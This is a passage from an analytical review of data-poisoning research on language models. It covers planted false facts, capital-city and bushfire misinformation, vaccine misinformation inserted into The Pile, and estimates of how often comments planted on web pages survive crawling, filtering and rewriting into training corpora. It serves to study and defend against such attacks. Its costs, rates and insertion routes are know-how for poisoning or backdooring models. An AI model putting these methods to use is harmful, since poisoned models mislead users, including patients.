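where E₀ is the error rate before the attack. After 200 poisoned examples, the error rate had risen by 34.9 percentage points for famous topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. The difference is 18.7 points. The paper's abstract reports "54.6% increased retrieval inaccuracy" on long-tail knowledge, which seems to be a relative figure, since 18.7 is about 54% of 34.9. ("Retrieval" here means recalling a fact from training, not looking up web pages.) Obscure topics also took about 40% fewer poisoned examples to reach the same level of damage.

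Subtracting the original error rate helps rule out the possibility that the models were already worse at obscure topics before fine-tuning. But ΔE includes every wrong answer, even those that don't repeat the planted detail. Peng and colleagues also did not report a control model fine-tuned on the same texts with the true detail left in. Some of the errors could therefore come from the fine-tuning itself, which might disturb weakly learned facts more than well-learned ones.

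The researchers repeated the comparison with 49 or 99 clean examples for each poisoned one. Errors rose less than before, by under about 40 points, but still rose more for obscure topics. The clean text came from WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than from rival accounts of the altered facts. So the test changed the attacker's share of the whole dataset but barely varied the amount of competing text on the topic.

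People may also be worse at noticing errors about obscure subjects. Peng and colleagues asked 200 college-educated participants to tell authentic facts from altered ones. The participants were right only 44% of the time, and their accuracy was about 20% higher on famous topics.

### Why obscure topics might be easier to corrupt

Peng and colleagues first explain why a consistent error does more damage than scattered ones. They treat part of the network as a table W that converts a key k, such as "Nvidia's founding year", into a value v, such as "1993". Suppose the model trains on the same key with a false value v′. With a learning rate γ, one step of training changes the table by

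δW = γ(v′ − Wk)kᵀ

If we then look up the same key, the output has moved by

δW·k = γ‖k‖²(v′ − Wk)

The term in brackets is the gap between the false value and the current output, so each step moves the output directly towards the false value. The steps add up if every poisoned text gives 1990, but largely cancel out if the texts give different wrong years, because they then point in different directions. In the runs with 99 parts clean text, 200 poison pills raised errors about obscure topics 65% more than randomly altered texts did, and errors about famous topics 33% more.

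The same equation applies to Nvidia and Lattice, so it can't explain why one is easier to corrupt than the other. Peng and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a model processes a famous fact so often in pretraining that it may store the fact in several places, and some copies could survive an attack. The second is that Nvidia's connections with graphics cards, gaming, AI and many other subjects may help the model recover the correct answer after some of its parameters have changed.

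Smaller models were easier to corrupt, as expected under the redundancy hypothesis. Compared with models of about 70 billion parameters, those with 7 or 8 billion had error increases 37% larger for famous topics and 64% larger for obscure ones. Models that developers had compressed by removing parameters were also more vulnerable than the originals. These results don't establish the hypothesis, since large and small models differ in other ways too.

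Larger models had no such advantage against the invented trigger phrases, perhaps because there was no correct meaning for a larger model to learn more firmly in pretraining, as there was a correct date for Nvidia's founding.

### Attacking several famous topics together

The connections that may protect famous topics can also spread damage between them. When Peng and colleagues combined poison pills about Nvidia with an equal number about AMD, another well-known chip maker, errors rose 26% more than in an attack on Nvidia alone. The AMD mixture did 23.5% more damage than a mixture with an unrelated topic and 12% more than one with Lattice. Adding unrelated poison therefore improved on the Nvidia attack by only about 2%, so the larger amount of poison doesn't seem to explain the AMD result. The researchers found no comparable gain from combining attacks on obscure topics.

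The attacks also increased errors about topics the attacker had not targeted. When errors about Nvidia rose by about 42 points, errors about AMD rose by about 15. In attacks on obscure topics, errors about neighbouring topics rose by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the target rose by about 65. Obscure topics are therefore easier to corrupt, but the damage spreads less. A count of the documents about a famous topic may need to include documents about related topics, because both the attacker and honest writers can affect a model's answers about Nvidia by writing about its competitors.

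### What fine-tuning can't settle

All of Peng and colleagues' results come from fine-tuning. The models had already learned about Nvidia and Lattice in pretraining, and the fine-tuning data contained little or nothing to contradict the altered details. The attacker's topic share in that data was close to 100% for both famous and obscure topics. The experiment therefore measured how firmly pretraining had fixed each fact, not what a model learns when true and false documents are mixed in one corpus. An attacker who plants text on the web usually can't ensure that the model trains on it last. Order can matter a great deal. In the backdoor experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison almost erased its effect.

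Peng and colleagues also sorted topics by popularity without counting how many pretraining documents mentioned each one. If the required number of poisoned examples were proportional to the number of clean documents, a topic with a tenth as many documents would need 90% fewer poisoned examples. They found that the obscure topics needed about 40% fewer. Nvidia and the other famous topics probably have far more than ten times as many documents as their obscure partners, so resistance to poisoning seems to grow much more slowly than the document count. This conclusion applies to models attacked after pretraining and might not hold when clean and poisoned documents are mixed from the start.

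### A thousand false statements about a capital city

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, mixed true and false statements. They chose capital cities, which are among the best-known facts, and continued training eight existing models with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters. For each targeted country, they added 1,000 statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin."

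Each poisoned model had a matched control, trained on the same number of rows, in the same order and with the same sentence patterns, except that the added statements named the true capital. Without a control, the effects of repetitive training are easy to mistake for the effects of false content. In one side experiment, a Llama model trained only on true statements answered every direct question about capitals correctly but failed all 768 tasks that required choosing between two options.

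Tian and Rizoiu tested direct answers by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the true and false capitals as the end of a sentence, averaged over tokens. The false capital scored higher in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. So pretraining on a famous fact did not prevent the models from learning to contradict it.

For the two smallest models, the paper reports the exact mixture. The new training data contained 465 true statements about each of 43 countries, and 11 of them also received false ones. With 500 false statements about a country, the attacker's share of the new data on that topic was 52% (500/965), and the false capital scored higher than the true one in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000, the share was 68%, and the false capital scored higher every time.

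The average strength of the preference also rose with the topic share. Tian and Rizoiu scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the true and false capitals were equally probable per token. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.17 to 0.61 as the share rose from 18% to 68%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.43 at a share of 52% and 0.57 at 68%. The scores are close to the shares, but this is probably partly a coincidence, because the score is not the model's probability of giving the false answer, and both models had already learned the true capitals in pretraining. Still, these runs come closer than Peng and colleagues' to showing what happens when true and false statements compete.

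Other runs in the paper also suggest that competing statements matter. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B preferred the false capital for all 12 countries tested after only 128 false statements per country, when the new training data contained no true statements about those capitals. But these models were larger and the researchers used a learning rate at least four times as high, so the lack of competing statements may not be the reason. In a separate run with 999 false statements spread across all the targets, the two smallest models never wrote a false capital in response to 55 prompts, although the probability of the false answer's first token rose from under 1% to about 13%.

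An attacker on the web would have much more trouble reaching these proportions for a famous fact. False statements made up about 35% of all the tokens in the smallest models' new training data, and the models went through the data three times. Even if the share of the whole corpus doesn't matter, the false statements outnumbered the true ones by more than two to one (1,000 to 465). If a million documents in a pretraining corpus stated a country's capital, the attacker would need over two million false ones to match that ratio. For a fact that appears in only 40 documents, the attacker would need 86, though that might be too few for the model to learn from.

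### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the false capital affected decisions that depended on it. In their game, Guess the Capital, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program has to pick the capital by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities. The model can't see the whole board, and its training contained no examples of the game.

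Each card has a code of seven binary digits, one for each question. A digit is 1 if the question names the card's city and 0 if it does not. The program records the model's answers as another seven digits and picks the card with the closest code. Any two codes differ in four positions, so one wrong answer can't change the result when the other six are right. For the false capital to beat the true one, the model's answers must match the false capital's code on at least three of the four questions where the two codes differ, or on two if the tie is broken in its favour.

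The table gives the results for 1,000 added statements per country.

| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions | False card picked, control | False card picked, poisoned | Correct card picked, control | Correct card picked, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
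| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

False picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. The game's error correction explains only part of the gap between direct answers and decisions. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the poisoned 0.5-billion-parameter model favoured the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. So the models had learned to complete a particular kind of sentence with the false capital, but they didn't apply it consistently to other questions. Testing with direct questions alone would overestimate how thoroughly the training had overwritten the fact.

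True statements in the training data don't seem to cause this shallowness. When Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements about the targets from the two smallest models' training data, no more boards switched from the true to the false capital than before. They ran this test only once for each model.

Direct questions can also miss damage. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital when asked directly in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one. In those cases, false training had made the false capital almost as probable as the true one. It also caused mistakes other than picking the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3, partly because a mixture of answers that fit different capitals can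 lead the program to a third card.

### Which clean text repairs a planted fact

After poisoning some models, Tian and Rizoiu trained them further on geography statements that left out the targeted countries. False answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. When the statements instead included those countries' true capitals, the models preferred the right answer about 99% of the time. Clean text therefore protected the models only when it covered the attacked fact itself. This supports counting clean documents by topic, although clean text without the trigger did slowly weaken the German-language backdoor.

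Models recovered less completely when false statements had replaced the true ones during poisoning than when both had appeared together. Correction again restored the direct answers, to between 96% and 100%, but the models then picked the correct card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picking and 88.4% for control models given the same correction. The planted capital explained few of these errors, since the program picked it on only 25 of 825 boards. Instead, the models' yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. Tian and Rizoiu saw this in three runs of one model, and similar tests with other models were inconclusive because the controls also deteriorated.

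### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

The capital-city statements were artificial, so Tian and Rizoiu also used a rumour that had circulated on Facebook. In January 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people over the bushfire season, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as the arrest of 183 arsonists. The fires were world news, but relatively few documents are likely to explain the difference between the two figures.

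The researchers put 100 short passages based on the posts into a training set of 256,000 tokens, 1.76% of which was false text. (They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) They trained one set of control models on corrected versions of the passages and another on neutral text. They then gave each model 12 prompts about the fires, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing, and repeated the experiment three times.

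Models trained on the false posts asserted that police had made arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 questions never mentioned arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. Results varied considerably across the three runs trained on the false posts, with two, five and eight assertions out of 12 answers.

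Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people for arson, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of the false answers. To find out whether the number or the wording of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu varied them separately. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to the false claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but described the legal action as charges never led to the false claim.

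The false passages probably filled a gap more than they displaced something the model had learned, so this result differs from overwriting a capital city. Before training on the posts, the model had not claimed in any answer that police arrested arsonists, and none of the final models gave the correct figure of 24 when asked how many people police had charged. Training on 25 passages produced the claim in 6 of 12 answers, about as many as 100 passages had in the matching run, but the researchers tried the smaller number only once. Those 25 passages made up 0.44% of the training tokens. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be about 26 billion tokens, and the experiment can't show whether 25 passages would have any effect if they were scattered through a corpus of that size.

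## Medical misinformation in The Pile

The experiments on Nvidia's founding date and on capital cities altered models that had already learned the true facts in pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch on a corpus that mixed false and accurate text on the same subjects. When they replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with vaccine misinformation, the model became more likely to produce harmful medical statements.

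The planted articles made up a much larger share of the training text about vaccines than of the corpus as a whole. Their share of the vaccine text was probably between 0.3% and 9%, which is still a small minority, and the measured effect was also small.

### Medical text in The Pile

The Pile is a public collection of 22 datasets that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020 for training language models. It includes web pages, research papers, books, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles. Alber and colleagues chose 20 topics from each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and counted how often The Pile refers to them. According to TechSpot, they found over 14 million references, in about 4.5% of all documents. In the paper's supplement, the counts vary widely between topics. Common terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure have the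 highest counts, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest.

The researchers also asked which datasets an attacker could reach if someone collected The Pile again today. They called a dataset "stable" if people moderate it through peer review, expert checks or something similarly strict, and "vulnerable" if not. Seven of the 22 datasets were vulnerable: two collections of web pages, GitHub, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, and subtitles from films and YouTube. Some of these classifications are debatable. They classed Wikipedia as stable because its volunteers police it, but an attacker looking for a data void would choose less popular articles, where the researchers note that vandalism may go unnoticed.

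*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from unmoderated web sources. Most of the medical text came from PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts, two collections of biomedical research that the US National Library of Medicine oversees. A corpus with less research literature would contain fewer clean documents on these topics, so the same attack would make up a larger share of each topic.

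### Writing and inserting the false articles

Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write articles that looked like medical research but contradicted accepted practice. NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers generated 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than US$100. At 5,000 articles per term, that is enough for ten terms, or half of the 20 topics in a field, and the other half served as controls.

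They then trained seven 1.3-billion-parameter models, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on unpoisoned text. For the other six, false articles on one of the three fields replaced either 0.5% or 1% of the training text. TechSpot describes these rates as percentages of the text on the attacked topics, but the supplement gives them as percentages of all training tokens, so the attacks were far larger than TechSpot's description implies.

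At the 0.5% rate, a model was trained on about 157 million poisoned tokens. The 50,000 articles for a field contain about 30 million tokens, so the model must have been trained on each article about five times on average, and about ten times at the 1% rate. In a real corpus, deduplication would probably remove many exact copies, so an attacker would have to write several times as many articles to supply the same amount of text.

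For vaccines, the team tried much lower poisoning rates and also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. The team trained all of these models itself and did not poison GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone's summary gives the impression that it did.

The researchers tested the models by having them continue openings such as "[topic] treatment" or "[topic] risks". Reviewers read hundreds of the passages and judged whether they were harmful. The prompts contain no false claims or attempts to trick the model, although Artsi and colleagues call them adversarial. However, five of the ten vaccine prompts are about possible harm, mentioning risks, dangers, side effects or what the vaccine "may cause". The comparison is fair because the clean and poisoned models received the same prompts, but the difference might be smaller for a question such as when a child should have a vaccine.

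### Harm on topics the attacker left alone

TechSpot reports that the models poisoned at 0.5% and 1% produced more harmful content about both the attacked topics and unrelated medical subjects. This may be because the models learned a general style of unsafe medical writing as well as particular false claims. Peng and colleagues saw a similar spread between related companies after fine-tuning.

The amount of poison may also explain it. A corpus share can be converted into a topic share by dividing the attacker's documents and the clean documents on the topic by the size of the corpus. If a is the attacker's share of the corpus and f is the fraction that consists of clean text on the topic, then

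s = a / (a + f)

Documents that mention any of the 60 topics make up about 4.5% of The Pile. If the topics were equally common and no document mentioned two of them, ten topics would account for 0.75%. The attacker's share of the text on those ten would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 40%, at the lower rate and 57% at the higher one. These estimates are probably too high, because documents often mention several topics and research papers tend to be long. Even so, the attacker may have supplied a large part of the models' training text on the attacked topics, so these runs are weak evidence about attacks that add only a few documents to a well-covered subject.

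### A rise of 4.8%, and what it is a percentage of

In the smallest attack that had a statistically significant effect, the researchers replaced one million of the 4-billion-parameter model's roughly 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the paper, as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 misinformation articles cost US$5 to generate.

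The wording could mean that harmful passages rose by 4.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 14.8%, or by 4.8% of their original rate, from 10% to 10.48%. The P value suggests the first reading. Carew, in a summary for doctors, gives it as 0.03836. This is exactly what a one-tailed test gives for z = 1.77, where z is the difference between the two rates divided by its standard error. If a clean model produces harmful passages at a rate p₀ and a poisoned model at a rate p₁, and reviewers rate n passages from each, then

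z = (p₁ − p₀) / √{ [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n }

and solving for n gives

n = z² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

If the increase was 4.8 percentage points, from 10% to 14.8%, detecting it would require about 290 passages per model. If it was a relative increase of 4.8%, from 10% to 10.48%, detecting it would require about 25,000. Starting from a rate of 50%, the requirements would be about 680 and 2,700. Since the reviewers read hundreds of passages, the increase was almost certainly in percentage points.

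If z is 1.77, the standard error of the 4.8-point estimate is about 2.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 10 points. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a reduction in harmful content where a one-tailed test counts only a change in the expected direction, would give P ≈ 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is reasonable evidence that the attack had some effect, but the estimate could easily be wrong by half.

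TechSpot gives another figure for the same poisoning rate, with over 7% of answers containing incorrect information. That figure may be for the smaller model, or it may be the total rate of wrong answers rather than the increase.

### The vaccine attack as a topic share

The total of 14 million references gives an average of about 233,000 for each of the 60 topics. The Pile has roughly 300 billion tokens, so the 4-billion-parameter model read about a third of it and would have met about 78,000 clean references to an average topic. If vaccines are about as common as the average topic, the attacker's topic share was

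s = 2,000 / (2,000 + 78,000) = 2.5%

Calculating from fractions of the corpus gives a lower figure. An average topic accounts for 4.5%/60 = 0.075% of The Pile, so planted text equal to 0.001% of the corpus would make up 0.001/(0.001 + 0.075) = 1.3% of the text on that topic. The two results differ mainly because the planted articles were shorter than the average document in The Pile, so they make up a larger share of the documents than of the text.

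An average can't show how common vaccines or any particular drug are, so these calculations give only a range. The table compares the same 2,000 articles with topics that appear more or less often.

| How common the topic is | Clean references the model would read | Attacker's share of documents | Attacker's share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the average | 311,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Average | 78,000 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
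| A quarter of the average | 19,000 | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| A hundredth of the average | 780 | 72% | 57% |

The first three rows give a plausible range for vaccines, from 0.3% to 9.3%. A drug name among the rarest of the 60 topics must have fewer references than the average, so 2,000 articles about it would make up more than 2.5% of the documents. If the drug had a hundredth of the average number of references, those articles would be a clear majority. The last row is hypothetical, but it shows why the same US$5 could have a much greater effect on an obscure medicine than on vaccines.

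Given the wide margin of error, a rise of 4.8 points is roughly consistent with the model repeating the planted claims in proportion to the attacker's share of the topic. The prompts also matter, because a question about the dangers of vaccines draws mainly on text about those dangers, and the attacker probably had a larger share of that text than of all text on vaccines.

The attacker used more than twice as much text as the 250 documents that reliably made much larger models produce gibberish after an invented phrase. The two behaviours are too different to compare exactly, but the contrast fits the idea that clean documents on the topic weaken an attack.

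Alber and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking LLaMA 2, a larger model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. They calculated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under US$100. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because LLaMA 2's corpus is 20 times as large. This assumes that the attacker's articles must make up the same share of the corpus, which is sensible for vaccines but could greatly overstate the number of articles needed for a drug that few people write about.

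### Why medical exams did not reveal the damage

The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried, which are sets of questions with fixed answers, many from medical exams. One benchmark, MedMCQA, covers over 2,000 healthcare topics, so even a model that gives badly wrong answers about vaccines could lose very few points. Models this small also probably answer many exam questions at random, which makes any harm from the poisoning harder to detect.

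Tian and Rizoiu later found the same weakness in a larger model. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions on subjects from algebra to anatomy. Its accuracy fell 4.39 points after it was trained on false statements about capital cities. But training on true statements about the same capitals had caused nearly all of that loss. The versions trained on true and false statements differed by only 0.31 points, which could be chance. A developer who saw the drop would have had no reason to suspect false statements in particular.

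### Attempts to repair or screen the answers

Alber and colleagues tried three common ways to make the poisoned models safer. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied a relevant research abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful content. But the first two tests had little chance of showing a benefit. The researchers ran them on the model with 0.001% poison, where completely undoing the attack would lower harmful content by only about 4.8 points, a difference they had barely detected earlier. They also acknowledge that the models had never been trained to follow instructions.

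Checking the answers afterwards worked better. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims, such as that a drug treats a disease. A program then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but about one in five of the passages it flagged were harmless.

### How far the result extends

The study used only one dataset, which Carew identifies as a significant limitation, and its models were small even by the standards of the time. It also had no models trained on accurate articles from the same generator, so some of the increase in harmful content could come from training on machine-written medical articles in general, whether true or false. Tian and Rizoiu used truthful controls but did not repeat the medical experiment.

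The models had also been trained only to predict text, whereas patients and doctors mostly use assistants that have gone through post-training and often look up sources. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for such assistants, malicious instructions hidden in a retrieved web page or clinical note are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

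Alber and colleagues inserted the false articles directly into the stream of training text, so every article reached the model. The US$5 paid only for writing them. An attacker on the web would also have to find places to publish 2,000 articles, and get them collected by the crawler and past the filters.

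## Planted web comments: how many reach the training corpus

In July 2026 Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker who tries to plant a comment on a random page from a public crawl has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into a training corpus. At that rate, getting 250 documents included would take about 190,000 attempts.

They also found that planted comments praising one well-known brand over its rival shifted the preferences of pretrained models by up to about 20 percentage points, but the larger models lost most of the shift when trained to follow instructions.

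### Why comments

Earlier researchers mostly studied how an attacker could get text into a corpus through sources with known addresses. Zhang and colleagues defended their 0.1% poisoning rate by citing Wikipedia. A previous study had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the English edition just before its regular public copies are made, and Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data used for an earlier version of the open model Olmo. Multiplying the two gives just under 0.3% of the corpus. The same study also considered attackers buying expired web domains that published datasets still list.

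A developer can monitor a handful of such sources. Comment sections are harder to monitor because they are spread over millions of unrelated sites, and an attacker can post in them without controlling the sites.

### Three stages, multiplied together

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It divides the route from web page to corpus into stages and estimates what proportion gets through each one:

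P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to what survived the stage before. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% carried comments. When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the comments survived, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters. So

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

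or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives about 190,000 attempts.

In this calculation, each attempt starts with a page picked at random from the crawl. More than 96% of attempts fail because the page has no comments, which an attacker could see before writing anything. A posted comment has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of inclusion, so an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 documents included. Most of the 190,000 attempts therefore go to searching for suitable pages, and an attacker with a list of pages that take comments would have much less to do.

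There are plenty of such pages. If 3.4% of Common Crawl's August 2026 archive carries comments, it contains about 73 million of them.

In a larger sample of 100 files from a December 2025 crawl, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with a commenting system, but only 84,429 of them (23%) let people post without creating an account. If the same proportion applies to the pages in the 3.4%, an attacker who never creates an account would need more than 800,000 attempts.

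The estimate may be too high for other reasons. Many sites block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't reveal, and moderators delete comments. The crawler also has to return to the page after the comment appears and before anyone removes it, which the three stages don't account for.

The number 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' test of a gibberish backdoor, in which the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The sample texts in Graf and colleagues' appendix are 40 or 50 words long, and a comment that short makes up a small part of its page. It is unknown whether 250 comments would plant even the gibberish backdoor.

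Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. They set up local copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that test comments appeared in both the saved page and the extracted text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, shows that propaganda on the live web can enter a crawl. It found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. But that network runs its own sites, so the finding doesn't show that comments planted on other sites reach the crawl. Filters may also remove text from the crawl before training.

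### What each filter removes

An extractor is meant to keep the readable text of a saved web page and remove the menus, program code and advertising slots. Graf and colleagues used Resiliparse, whose documentation lists a setting for treating comment sections as main content. Trafilatura, another common extractor, outputs comments together with the main text in its basic use. The 71.9% therefore depends on the extractor and its settings, which developers choose for other reasons. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared both extractors with Common Crawl's ready-made text files. Models trained on either extractor's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on the paper's main benchmark measure, but most older open corpora used the ready-made files.

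The remaining filters come from the pipeline that produced the training data for *Olmo 3*. Its developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They discarded pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, had too many symbols, were highly repetitive, contained common spam phrases or were not in English. These rules cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Most of them apply to the whole page, so a short comment under an ordinary article has little effect on whether the page is kept.

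Deduplication removed most of what was left. Exact copies made up 67% of the collection, and 23% of the remaining documents were near-copies, such as the same article with a different header. The developers kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies, so if an attacker adds a comment to an old article, the version with the comment may replace the clean one.

A third step removes extra copies of long passages that appear in many places, keeping at least one. Graf and colleagues tested only the removal of duplicate documents, so if an attacker pasted the same long comment under thousands of articles, far fewer copies could reach the corpus than their estimate suggests.

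Finally, a classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles texts chosen as good examples. The developers sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then sampled more from the higher levels. In their example, the lowest 40% of pages are dropped and the best 5% appear seven times. A planted comment on a highly rated page could therefore appear several times in the training data, which the inclusion probability doesn't reflect.

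After deduplication, 9.7 billion of Olmo 3's original 252.6 billion documents remained, or 3.8%. The figure for pages with comments, 5.5%, is similar. The two are not strictly comparable, because many of Olmo 3's duplicates come from repeated crawls of the same page over the years, but there is no evidence here that the filters remove pages with comments at an especially high rate.

These numbers would differ for other pipelines. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), the developers of FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, removed near-duplicates within each crawl separately, because doing so across all crawls brought little benefit. A comment that stays online for years could enter such a corpus once per crawl.

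### Advertisements don't get through

Advertisements seem unlikely to reach the training corpus, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 advertising units on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the units were empty placeholders. An advertisement usually appears only when a visitor's browser runs the code in the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

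Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots then filled, but 76% of the units were separate embedded pages, whose contents the browser hides from the main page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it from an advertiser. About two-thirds of this was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner places directly.

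### What survives rewriting by another model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Olmo 3's second training stage, for instance, includes 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers generated from Reddit. To test how rewriting affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted each of the four attacks designed by Zhang and colleagues into 257 to 310 documents that had passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

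Text that depended on an odd surface form rarely survived. The trigger followed by gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and the pattern that teaches a model to repeat its prompt survived in 1.0%. A jailbreaking backdoor needs both the trigger and the harmful answer, but the answer survived 70% of the time and the trigger only 6.7%. Claims that one brand or thing is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

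If a developer rewrote the whole corpus this way, the attempts needed for 250 gibberish documents would rise from about 190,000 to about 16 million (190,000/0.012). For 250 documents with a claim about a brand, they would rise only to about 290,000. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, which a false claim in plain English has and gibberish lacks. Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against invented trigger phrases but only weakly against misinformation. Graf and colleagues tried only one rewriting model and one instruction, so other combinations could remove more or less.

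### Three pairs of brands

Since claims survive best, the researchers used them for their training runs. They took three brand pairs from Zhang and colleagues' list (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and planted short exchanges in which someone asks which is better and the answer always favours the first brand. They trained models of five sizes, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and measured how often each model preferred the first brand. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and measured again.

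Clean models preferred the favoured brand between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
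| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At 0.1%, the pretrained models all shifted by about the same amount, which looks like a ceiling. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The amount of planted text also grew, because larger models trained on larger corpora. The same 0.001% share meant about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

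The growth fits the idea that the absolute amount of poison matters more than its share of the corpus. But model size also grew twentyfold, and larger models may learn more from each comment.

The two corpus sizes imply about 40 training tokens per parameter. If that ratio also applies to the models in between, the same table includes some smaller and larger models that trained on similar amounts of planted text, even though its share of their training data differed tenfold.

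| Planted tokens (smaller model, larger model) | Shift in the smaller model | Shift in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 9.5 (65 million, 0.01%) | 11.1 (709 million, 0.001%) |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | 16.0 (150 million, 0.01%) | 11.2 (1.3 billion, 0.001%) |
| 2.6 million and 2.8 million | 18.6 (65 million, 0.1%) | 17.6 (709 million, 0.01%) |
| 6.0 million and 5.2 million | 20.1 (150 million, 0.1%) | 18.7 (1.3 billion, 0.01%) |

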